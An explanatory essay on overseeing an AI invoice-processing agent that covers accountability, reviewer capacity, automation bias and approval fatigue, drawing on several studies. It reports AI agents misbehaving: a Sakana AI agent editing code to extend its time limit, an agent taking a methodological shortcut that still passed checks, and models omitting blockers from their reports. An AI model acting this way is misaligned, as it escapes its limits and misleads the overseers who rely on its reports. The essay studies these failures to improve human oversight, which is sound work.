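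The researchers compared what workers wanted with what agents could do. They put tasks that agents could do but workers wanted to keep in a "red light" zone, and tasks that workers had little desire to hand over and agents had little ability to do in a "low priority" zone. They then matched tasks with the companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The Stanford SALT Lab, which ran the project, reports that 41.0% of these matches fell into these two zones. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O'Donnell (2026) notes that experts thought agents well suited to verifying customers' credit ratings, but sales representatives did not want agents to do this. Law clerks, however, welcomed help with checking that cases were making progress.

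The experts' ratings are out of date because agents can do far more than they could in early 2025. Many low-priority tasks have probably become red-light tasks, which agents can do but workers would still rather keep. The workers' wishes may have changed less, but a finance manager can't learn what her six clerks want from an average across 104 occupations. She can ask them the same two questions about each task on the list.

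Which tasks people want humans to keep also depends on their position. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2026), Hu, Cao and colleagues held workshops with 23 managers and workers about agents that stand in for managers. A vice president thought an agent could take over introducing new staff, which he found repetitive. A worker with a year or two of experience wanted a real person to do it. If the vice president alone had drawn up the task list, this task would have gone to the agent.

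Staff preferences shouldn't determine how every task on the list is assigned. Updating bank details is among the most dangerous tasks to automate, even though the work is dull and the clerks might gladly hand it over.

### Know-how that staff keep back

The people in the Stanford survey lost nothing by answering honestly, but the clerks may be reluctant to fill in the task list because, like Peter, they could be helping to abolish their own jobs. A clerk who explains what is odd about building firms' invoices also provides the instructions the agent was missing.

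Managers can feel the same reluctance about their own work. One manager in Hu and colleagues' workshops said he probably wouldn't authorise an agent that could do his job, because he would then have to ask what his position was for. The participants were inventing stories about future workplaces, so the study shows the motive exists but not how often people act on it.

Another manager in the workshops said that nobody can collect a lifetime of experience in a knowledge base. If Joan leaves the line about odd suppliers blank, she may fear for her job, or she may never have had to put into words how she recognises them. A colleague can draw out much of this unspoken knowledge by watching her sort 50 old invoices and asking about each decision. That won't work if she is afraid, which is another reason to make the promise on jobs and pay first.

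The company could also leave some of the knowledge with staff. The agent could send invoices from odd suppliers to the clerk who knows them, without anyone having to write down her methods. This automates less, but it gives her a reason to name those suppliers. However, the company would lose her knowledge when she left. It could pay the two clerks who retire next year to write down what they know, since they have the least to fear from doing so.

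### Who decides, and who takes the blame

A task list doesn't show who will have to explain the result. In their interviews, Lee and colleagues found that workers needed different things depending on the role of the AI system:

- As an assistant, the system advised and the worker decided. Workers needed help with checking the advice. One radiologist wanted to know when the quality of a scan made the system less reliable.
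- As an arbiter, the system decided and the worker explained. Bankers needed reasons they could give to customers, and advice on what would lead to a different decision.
- As a manager, the system directed the work. Workers needed to see and challenge its patterns. A crew member at a multinational chain wondered why the same colleague always got the same station.

The invoice agent can have all of these roles at once. It assists the clerks, but it is an arbiter for the helpline staff who explain late payments. If its software also decides which clerk checks which invoice, it manages the clerks too. A better explanation on the clerks' screen would not help the helpline staff, who need to see why a payment is late and whom to ask about it.

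The role can also change without anyone deciding it should. A recruiting director in the study said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Peter is in a similar position if he can sign an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form and face his supervisor to return one. He formally makes the decision, but the agent's proposal stands unless he is willing to go through that process. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning the worker still answers for a decision that has partly or wholly passed to the system.

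The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish had already called the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash; here, the nearest person protects the system and its designers by absorbing the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Suppose Joan signs 400 payments in a day and one of them is a £30,000 duplicate. The log shows her name and the time, but not that she had 72 seconds for each payment or that the earlier bill wasn't on her screen. An auditor could easily conclude that Joan was careless. One worker in the workshops on manager agents expected to "take the fall" if she followed an agent's advice and it went wrong.

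The idea shouldn't excuse every mistake a reviewer makes. If Joan had six minutes, the delivery record and a free choice, but never opened the record, the company can fairly ask her why. If she lacked any of these, the company should first ask whoever arranged her work.

### Four conditions for overseeing an agent

According to *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, people overseeing an agent need to know what it can do and where it tends to fail. They must also be able to observe its steps as well as its results, control what it may do, and intervene before a failure does serious harm.

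Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build agents concentrate on ways for people to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Similarly, Joan can press the invoice company's "Pause" button whenever she likes, but she can't tell when she should unless she can see the delivery record beside the invoice.

Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. The agent's final figures fell within the permitted margin, so it appeared to pass. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong" after the scientists went through the agent's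 steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

An invoice agent could take a similar shortcut by matching each bill to any open order from the same supplier with the same total. The payment would usually be correct, but it could be wrong if a supplier had two orders for £4,200 and had delivered only one. Reviewers who looked only for wrong payments would not discover the shortcut until it cost money, so they should also trace a few correct payments back to the documents the agent used.

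Staff can't check everything an agent does. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking an agent to explain itself is no substitute for checking its work, because its explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. For invoices, a one-line record of the order and delivery note behind each payment would be more useful than a full log.

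Instructions alone are not enough to control an agent. In 2024 Sakana AI tested a scientific research agent that was supposed to finish its experiments within a time limit. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. This is a good reason to enforce the task list through access rights.

The laboratory cases show how an agent's failure can escape notice, but not how often this happens in an office. Testing agents was also the scientists' main task, and they had more expertise and probably more time than most clerks. Nobody has yet measured how much the four conditions increase the share of failures that overseers catch. The conditions are most useful for checking whether a company has given its overseers a real job. Passi and Singh add that deployers must provide dedicated time and staff for oversight.

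### How much two people can check

Suppose a careful check takes six minutes, enough to open the order and the delivery record, compare the quantities and search for earlier bills from the same supplier. Checking all 400 daily invoices would then take 40 hours. A reviewer can't do this well for a whole day, and the clerks have other work, so suppose each spends three hours a day on it. The company would need 14 reviewers, but it has six clerks and will have four after next year.

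If it assigns two of them, they have six hours a day between them, enough to check 60 invoices carefully. That is 15% of the total, so the other 340 go out each day without a careful check.

The company should time real checks before it relies on the six minutes, and define each check by the evidence a reviewer must look at. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. Reviewers should therefore be told to "compare the quantity billed with the quantity received" rather than just to "review the invoice".

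*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it a crucial open question how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. For accounts payable, the number of invoices is a better measure than the number of agents, because a single agent already produces more than the department can read.

Employers can easily overlook the time staff spend making AI usable. In a survey by Glean, which sells AI software for workplaces, 6,000 digital workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week on this work, including giving the AI context, checking its output and fixing its mistakes, according to the newsletter Confluence (2026). The figure is self-reported and covers all kinds of AI use, but even half that time would matter to a department of four.

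### Choosing which invoices to read

The two reviewers could draw their 60 invoices at random. On average, the sample would contain 1.2 of the day's eight faulty ones, and on 27% of days it would contain none. This is poor protection against bad payments, but it gives the company an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong. After 20 working days, the reviewers would have read 1,200 invoices, including about 24 faulty ones. If they recognised all of them, the company could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between 1.3% and 3%.

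They could instead read the riskiest invoices, such as those with large amounts, new suppliers or incomplete deliveries. The clerks' knowledge of odd suppliers is especially useful here. If the 60 riskiest invoices contained five of the eight faulty ones, the reviewers would see about four times as many faults as with a random sample. They would also prevent costlier mistakes, since one £30,000 duplicate costs as much as 600 errors of £50. The danger is that nobody checks the invoices the rules classify as safe. If the agent starts making a new kind of mistake on small bills from familiar suppliers, the company may not find out for months.

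Ordinary software can check all 400 invoices for two bills from the same supplier for the same amount, and compare the quantity billed with the quantity received. These rules would catch many of the duplicates and short deliveries described earlier. They would also raise false alarms, for example by flagging a monthly rent payment as a duplicate, and miss any error nobody wrote a rule for, such as misreading "10 units" when it means ten boxes. A second AI model might catch some of these errors, but it could also misread the same form in the same way, so the company would have to test it on invoices with known faults.

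The best use of six hours is probably a mixture. The table assumes that the automated checks stop 30 invoices a day. Except for the random sampling figure, the numbers of faulty invoices are guesses that the company would have to replace with its own figures.

| Method | Invoices the clerks read | Faulty ones among them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 60 | 1.2 on average | Most of that day's faults |
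| Selection by risk | 60 | 5 | Faults in invoices that look safe |
| Automated checks | 30 | 5 | Errors that no rule describes |
| Mixture | 30 stopped by the checks, 20 by risk, 10 at random | 6 | About two faults a day |

Checking the ten random invoices lets the company find out if its rules stop working. These checks would normally find only about one fault a month, but they would find about ten if the agent suddenly got 5% of the supposedly safe invoices wrong.

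Even with the mixture, about two faulty invoices a day go unreviewed, and the reviewers will miss some of the ones they read. Management can accept that loss, pay for more reviewers or give the agent fewer invoices, but it shouldn't use clerks' signatures to hide the choice. In its notice, the company promised that a clerk would sign every payment. If the clerks check 60 invoices and sign 400, they take responsibility for 340 payments they haven't properly examined. The finance manager could instead release those 340 herself as a batch, provided they pass the automated checks and stay below a set amount. She would then be responsible for her own decision to leave them unread. The company would have to send the clerks a new notice first.

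### Does it matter what people call the agent?

Some employers describe agents as colleagues, with names and job titles. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, from Boston University and a BCG research institute, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, mostly in the US. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appeared on their company's organisation or workflow chart. The paper illustrates the practice with an imaginary accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews.

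They then tested whether the label affects how carefully people check the work. Of the managers surveyed, 857 took part and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, which were budgets for the finance managers and job descriptions for the others. The researchers randomly told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool the manager had used, from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or from a human employee called Alex. Both ALEX-3 and Alex supposedly reported to the manager and appeared on the organisation chart. The documents were the same under all three labels.

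Overall, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors the manager found with the share of the manager's objections that were correct. The average score was 0.48 for the AI tool and almost exactly the same for the AI employee.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose companies already had agents on the chart:

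| Outcome in this subgroup | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or about 16% |
| Share of planted errors found | 37% | Down 7 percentage points, or about 19% |
| Asked for a second reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | Up 22 points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 points |

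The human label did not produce a similar drop in the review score. The managers apparently treated the AI employee as someone else's responsibility and did not check its work as they would have checked a person's.

The subgroup is small, however. The researchers could score the reviews of 713 managers. If 23% of them had agents on the chart, the subgroup has about 164 people, or some 55 for each label, so a few careless reviewers could shift the average noticeably. By the usual statistical test, a gap this large between the two kinds of company would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments. That is reasonable evidence if the researchers planned this comparison from the start, but the public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention it, and the full analysis plan is not public.

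The organisation chart may not be the cause either. Companies with agents on the chart were larger, and their managers were less often directors or executives. The researchers found that company size, working in the technology industry and daily AI use did not explain the pattern, but they do not report testing whether seniority did.

The requests for a second reviewer can also be interpreted more kindly than as "passing the buck", which is how Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described them in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). The experiment rewarded managers for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had found more. The average manager in this subgroup found fewer than four in ten, so asking was often right. Their decisions about whether to ask also fitted their performance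 better with the "AI employee" label than with the "AI tool" label.

Much of the publicity left out these limits. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), states that managers found 18% fewer errors, and O'Donnell repeats the figure as if it held for managers in general. The 18% figure may come from the share of errors found, which fell by about 19% in the subgroup according to the rounded figures in the March draft. The draft supports neither 16% nor 18% for managers as a whole.

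The draft also dates the experiment to January 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake. According to the registration, the university's ethics board approved the study in December 2025 and the experiment ran from 9 to 16 January 2026. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a later version from July 2026, which has the new subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight* and still reports a drop of about 16% in the same subgroup. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, also says that the overall differences were not significant.

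This evidence is enough to justify calling the software "the invoice agent", which costs nothing, though it would be too weak to justify an expensive measure. The experiment also found no sign that the "AI employee" label makes managers more eager to adopt AI, though companies use the label partly for that purpose.

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends what sounds like the opposite: treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. The invoice company can do all of that with its task list and daily sample, without giving the agent a first name or a place on the organization chart.

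### A named owner for the agent

One manager told Wiles's team that when the company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Kevin can't answer, and the company can't discipline it. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have a human owner who is held responsible if it does something wrong.

At the invoice company, the owner is the finance manager, who is already named on the review screen. She also needs the power to act. Passi and Singh advise deployers to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, have work redone, inspect its records and contest its output. If the IT department controls the agent's access and the vendor keeps the records, the finance manager may be able to do little more than Joan, despite being more senior.

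Wiles's rule is also too simple for an agent that makes eight mistakes a day, because the owner would be at fault every day. Passi and Singh would have the companies that build agents share responsibility with those that deploy them. The two views are compatible if the company names one person everyone can turn to and holds each person responsible for what they could decide.

| Who | Answers for | Needs |
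|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | The task list, the agent's permissions, the number of checks and the payments released unread | The power to stop the agent, a budget for reviewers and access to the vendor's records |
| Clerk | Carrying out the agreed check on the invoices she reads | Six minutes for each, the order and delivery record, and the right to refuse |
| IT department | Setting the agent's access as agreed and keeping the logs | Written instructions from the finance manager |
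| Vendor | Known faults and changes to the model | A contract that requires it to report them |

If the £30,000 duplicate is paid, the company can then trace the cause. If Joan read the invoice, had the earlier bill in front of her and signed anyway, her team leader should talk to her. If the payment was among the 340, the finance manager has to explain why the automated checks let it through and whether 60 invoices a day are enough. If the vendor had changed how the agent compares invoice numbers without telling anyone, the company should raise it with the vendor, not with Joan.

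## How reviewers stop noticing an agent's failures

Research on pilots, plant operators and luggage screeners found long ago that conscientious people miss faults when nearly everything they check is fine, and the first experiments with AI agents suggest the same. If Joan signs a £30,000 duplicate with the earlier bill in front of her, a team leader who blames laziness will often be wrong. The invoice company's reviewers can stop paying attention even when they have six minutes for each invoice.

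### How scrutiny fades

Suppose Joan starts reviewing in January. She reads 30 invoices a day, half of the 60 that the company checks carefully, and at first she opens every delivery record. Even then her attention sags during each session. Vigilance, the psychologists' term for the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, wears off quickly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from earlier experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Joan reviews for three hours a day, and because comparing documents is more active than watching a dial, she may last longer than half an hour, but probably not three hours without a break.

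By March the reviewer has seen more than a thousand invoices, nearly all of them correct, and she begins to answer supplier emails between checks. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that this kind of complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

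An invoice arrives for 100 boxes, and the delivery record shows 90, but the agent has marked the two as matching. Joan, the reviewer, wonders whether she has misread the record, and signs off. Researchers call this automation bias, which means accepting a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence, or trusting it over evidence you already have. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions and training do not prevent it, and that teams are prone to it too.

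Joan is also losing track of what is going on. When she typed invoices herself, she knew a supplier had already billed that week because she had entered the first bill on Tuesday. Now she sees only a fraction of the invoices, in no particular order, and a second bill looks like any other. Her skill at the work may also fade, which is a matter for training.

Finally, signing becomes a habit, and the reviewer stops taking in what she signs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Bainbridge noticed something similar in control rooms, where operators had to keep a log to stay alert but could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Signing takes even less attention than keeping a log.

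These changes can come in a different order, and they reinforce one another. A reviewer who has lost track of the suppliers has more reason to trust the agent, and that trust gives the reviewer less reason to learn about the suppliers.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

As an agent improves, its reviewer finds faults less often, and that alone can make her worse at finding them. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this effect with a task modelled on luggage screening, in which people looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

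Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in their search task when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a search of more realistic luggage images, and people still missed many of the rare objects. An "undo" button is therefore worth giving reviewers, but it won't prevent all of their misses.

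If the 60 daily invoices are a random sample and the agent gets 2% wrong, the two reviewers together come across about one error a day. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, they come across one every 17 working days, after about 100 hours of checking. Each reviewer would go more than six weeks, on average, between errors.

The better agent may still be a good purchase. Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of the faults at the higher error rate and only 50% at the lower one. They would miss a fault about every four working days with the old agent and about every 33 with the new one. But with the new agent, the company would be paying for 200 hours of checking to catch a single wrong payment, and it might reasonably ask whether the clerks could do something more useful.

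Choosing invoices by risk also helps keep reviewers alert. With the mixture of methods described earlier, about 10% of the 60 invoices would be faulty, compared with 2% of a random sample. The ten random invoices would still hardly ever contain a fault, and if the screen labels them "random sample", reviewers will soon learn to relax when they see the label. The company should therefore shuffle them in with the rest, without the label. Planting errors would also make faults less rare, and the company could use them to measure what share of faults reviewers catch.

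Wolfe's percentages are unsuitable for a business case because people in such experiments glance at a picture for a few seconds, whereas a clerk compares documents for several minutes and can follow a fixed routine. The effect on clerks is probably in the same direction, but its size may differ.

### Can an AI system be too good?

An economist would say that Joan's declining effort is partly rational. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, built a simple model in which a person checks a machine's work only if the chance of an error is large enough to justify the effort. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company £300 on average, and a check takes six minutes of a clerk's time, which costs £2. At an error rate of 2%, a check that always worked would save £6 on average, which is more than it costs. At 0.1%, it would save only 30p. Joan has even less incentive to check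 than the company does, because she keeps none of the money saved.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on recruiters in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, before AI agents were common. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. He could score their answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI system that was right about 85% of the time, others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and others received no help. The experiment also included a perfect system for comparison. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was and practised with it first.

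In an experiment, recruiters with a weaker AI system spent longer on applications, followed the AI less automatically and, by the experiment's measure, judged candidates more accurately than those with a better system. Most of this difference came from the more experienced recruiters. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which applied the experiment to agents in 2026, calls the results "clear and striking".

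The difference in accuracy is much smaller in figures calculated by the behavioural scientist Jason Collins. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), he reports that recruiters made the right choice about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The weaker system had a clearer advantage on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, but that result was only just statistically significant, and Collins doubts it would show up again. He also points out that the instructions described the two systems differently, with words such as "very well" and "well", so it is hard to know what the recruiters were reacting to.

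His more serious objection is that the recruiters made the better system less accurate by overruling it. It was right 85% of the time on its own, but only 74% of the time after they intervened.

The finding that people put in less effort with a better system is plausible and fits the older research, but it would be foolish to buy a worse agent because of it. If the invoice company chose an agent that got 5% of invoices wrong in order to keep Joan alert, it would have 20 faulty invoices a day instead of eight, and most of them would never reach her. The experiment also suggests that human review is worth paying for when the reviewer has information the agent lacks. The recruiters were guessing at mathematical ability from a CV, so they probably had little to add to a good prediction. A clerk who knows that "10 units" means ten boxes can correct the agent.

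### Silent defects and confident reviewers

The most detailed evidence on how people review an agent's work comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with 36 people mentioned earlier. Researchers from the National University of Singapore and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked participants to build small programs with a coding agent. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed.

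An automatic check ran on every program before the participant could hand it over. It caught the visible failures, with a comment explaining what was wrong, but missed the silent defects. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions, so passing it did not guarantee that a program was correct.

In one task, the program had to add up what each gym member owed. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but the supplied example still worked. A participant could find the bug by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

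Participants readily identified the visible failures, and since they could not hand over a program until it passed, they had little choice. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The other attempts broke down at different points:

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
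| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few people skipped checking altogether. Most of the misses came from checks that could never have revealed the defect. In accounts payable, an equivalent check would be confirming that the invoice total matches the total in the payment queue, which Joan could do perfectly 60 times a day without ever discovering a short delivery.

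Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at four or five out of five. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not; in the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. The paper reports confidence scores and catch rates only for the silent defects, so it cannot show whether participants were more confident in programs that were correct.

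Time was more informative, with people averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also typed for a smaller share of the session, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring reviewers by clicks could therefore mislead an employer about how carefully they are working. Data from eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch did not reliably show who was about to miss something.

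Knowledge of the work also mattered. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. About 92% of participants went beyond the automatic check in both rounds, but more of them recognised the defects in the second. Every participant received feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice. One participant also began to suspect a trap in the questions, which few clerks would do in their ordinary work.

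A visible failure may make reviewers more attentive for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real difference may well be smaller. If the difference is real, the reviewer of an agent that is right 98% of the time will nearly always have time to relax again before its next failure.

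This was a laboratory study of short programming exercises, and several participants said that little was at stake. The catch rate also varied by defect, from 8% for one task to 75% for the gym bills. The most worrying detail for the invoice company is that reviewers missed most of the silent defects even though two thirds of the programs were faulty, so the rarity of errors can't have been the reason.

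### A clearer display of the agent's work

Reviewers might do better if they could more easily see what the agent had done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees at a large technology firm. The agent was part of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system. It uses a web browser on someone's behalf and keeps a step-by-step record with screenshots.

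In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs and reviewed its work. One job was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, made six times, was to estimate the price for a child when the agent could not find it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Participants complained that the record of the agent's work was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

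The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, for instance that the family did not live in Washington state. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different questions, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed mostly the agent's plan, and a mistake in one step can be easy to miss when the overall plan is sensible.

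For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification that linked each requirement to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
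| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. They found errors about 15% faster, although with so few people this could be chance. They also became more confident in the mistakes they still made. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to this, since a tick appeared whenever the agent had recorded the requirement as met, even if the record was wrong.

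The invoice company should consider this before it puts a green "matched" beside every payment. It could instead display the two quantities neutrally, so that Joan has the same information and can draw her own conclusion.

### What the agent's summary leaves out

Any display that relies on the agent's own account will be wrong when that account is wrong. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent was ordering pizza and recorded that it had put three items in the basket. A participant believed the record, but the basket contained only two.

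An account can also mislead by omission. When OpenAI announced its newest models in November 2026 with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reported that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model had. OpenAI's safety report on the models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions, but a deployer that uses the same model in another product can't assume it includes those instructions.

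If the warehouse system is down for an hour, the agent may be unable to open the delivery records for 50 invoices, so it relies on the orders alone and queues the payments. That evening it correctly reports that it has processed 400 invoices. Joan could read that report carefully and learn nothing about the 50. The company therefore needs a record that the agent does not write. The warehouse system can log which delivery records the agent opened, and ordinary software can hold back any payment for which the agent did not open a delivery record.

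### One approval after another

Approval fatigue is easiest to study in programming, where agents have asked people for permission many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

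A better test of reviewers' attention is to include a dangerous request among the safe ones. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check that uses AI to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

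People added almost nothing to the automated check. They refused six dangerous commands that it would have let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. People protecting their own files or their employer's money might read more closely. The drop from 17% to 5% may be only partly due to fatigue, because the people who got through the most requests could have been the hastiest already. Still, the gap between people and software is too large for these limitations to explain all of it.

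The comparison is imperfect because some errors are easier to spot in software than in billing. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, whereas a duplicate bill under a new number looks like any other bill. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The main lesson for the invoice company is about the number of approvals. If Joan had to sign all 400 invoices at 72 seconds each, she would reach her fiftieth signature after an hour. With 30 careful checks a day, she would not reach fifty on any day.

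Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions might also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some had surely changed their minds about what they wanted, so the difference is weak evidence that users read plans more closely. But the clerks may well give more thought to a rule such as "pay part deliveries in full if the rest is due within a week" than to the hundredth payment made under it.

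### Do experienced users oversee agents better?

Some people who stop approving an agent's actions still pay attention to what it does. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

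Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step as a beginner to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the same increase in interruptions slight.

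The data show that oversight changes with experience, but not that it improves, because they count interruptions and not failures. Suppose a beginner's agent makes 10 serious mistakes in 100 turns, and she interrupts five of them. An expert gives the agent harder work, it makes 30 serious mistakes in 100 turns, and he interrupts nine. He interrupts nearly twice as often, but he catches 30% of the mistakes and she catches 50%. These numbers are invented, but the published figures would not reveal a difference like this, because they would include only the interruptions.

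Some of the rise also comes from how the product works. A beginner can stop a bad action by refusing permission, which does not count as an interruption, but an expert who has switched off permission requests can stop it only by interrupting. Most interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which the company's own model sorted by reason, users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%.

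Anthropic acknowledges several of these points, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop alone doesn't show whether oversight got worse or staff had less to correct.

Programmers also have an advantage over clerks because they can run a program to see whether it works. Clerks may not discover a wrong payment until weeks later, when a supplier's statement shows a discrepancy, or they may never discover it. The invoice company could copy the experts' approach only if its reviewers had something to watch, such as a daily list of payments that differ from a supplier's usual pattern.

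### What helps at the moment of review

Asking people to be careful does little, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right. A second signature also helps less than one might expect. In a flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000) found that pairs were just as likely as single people to miss events the automated system had failed to report. Each clerk may sign more easily if she knows a colleague will also look at the invoice. The evidence for dropping agents' job titles, described earlier, is limited.

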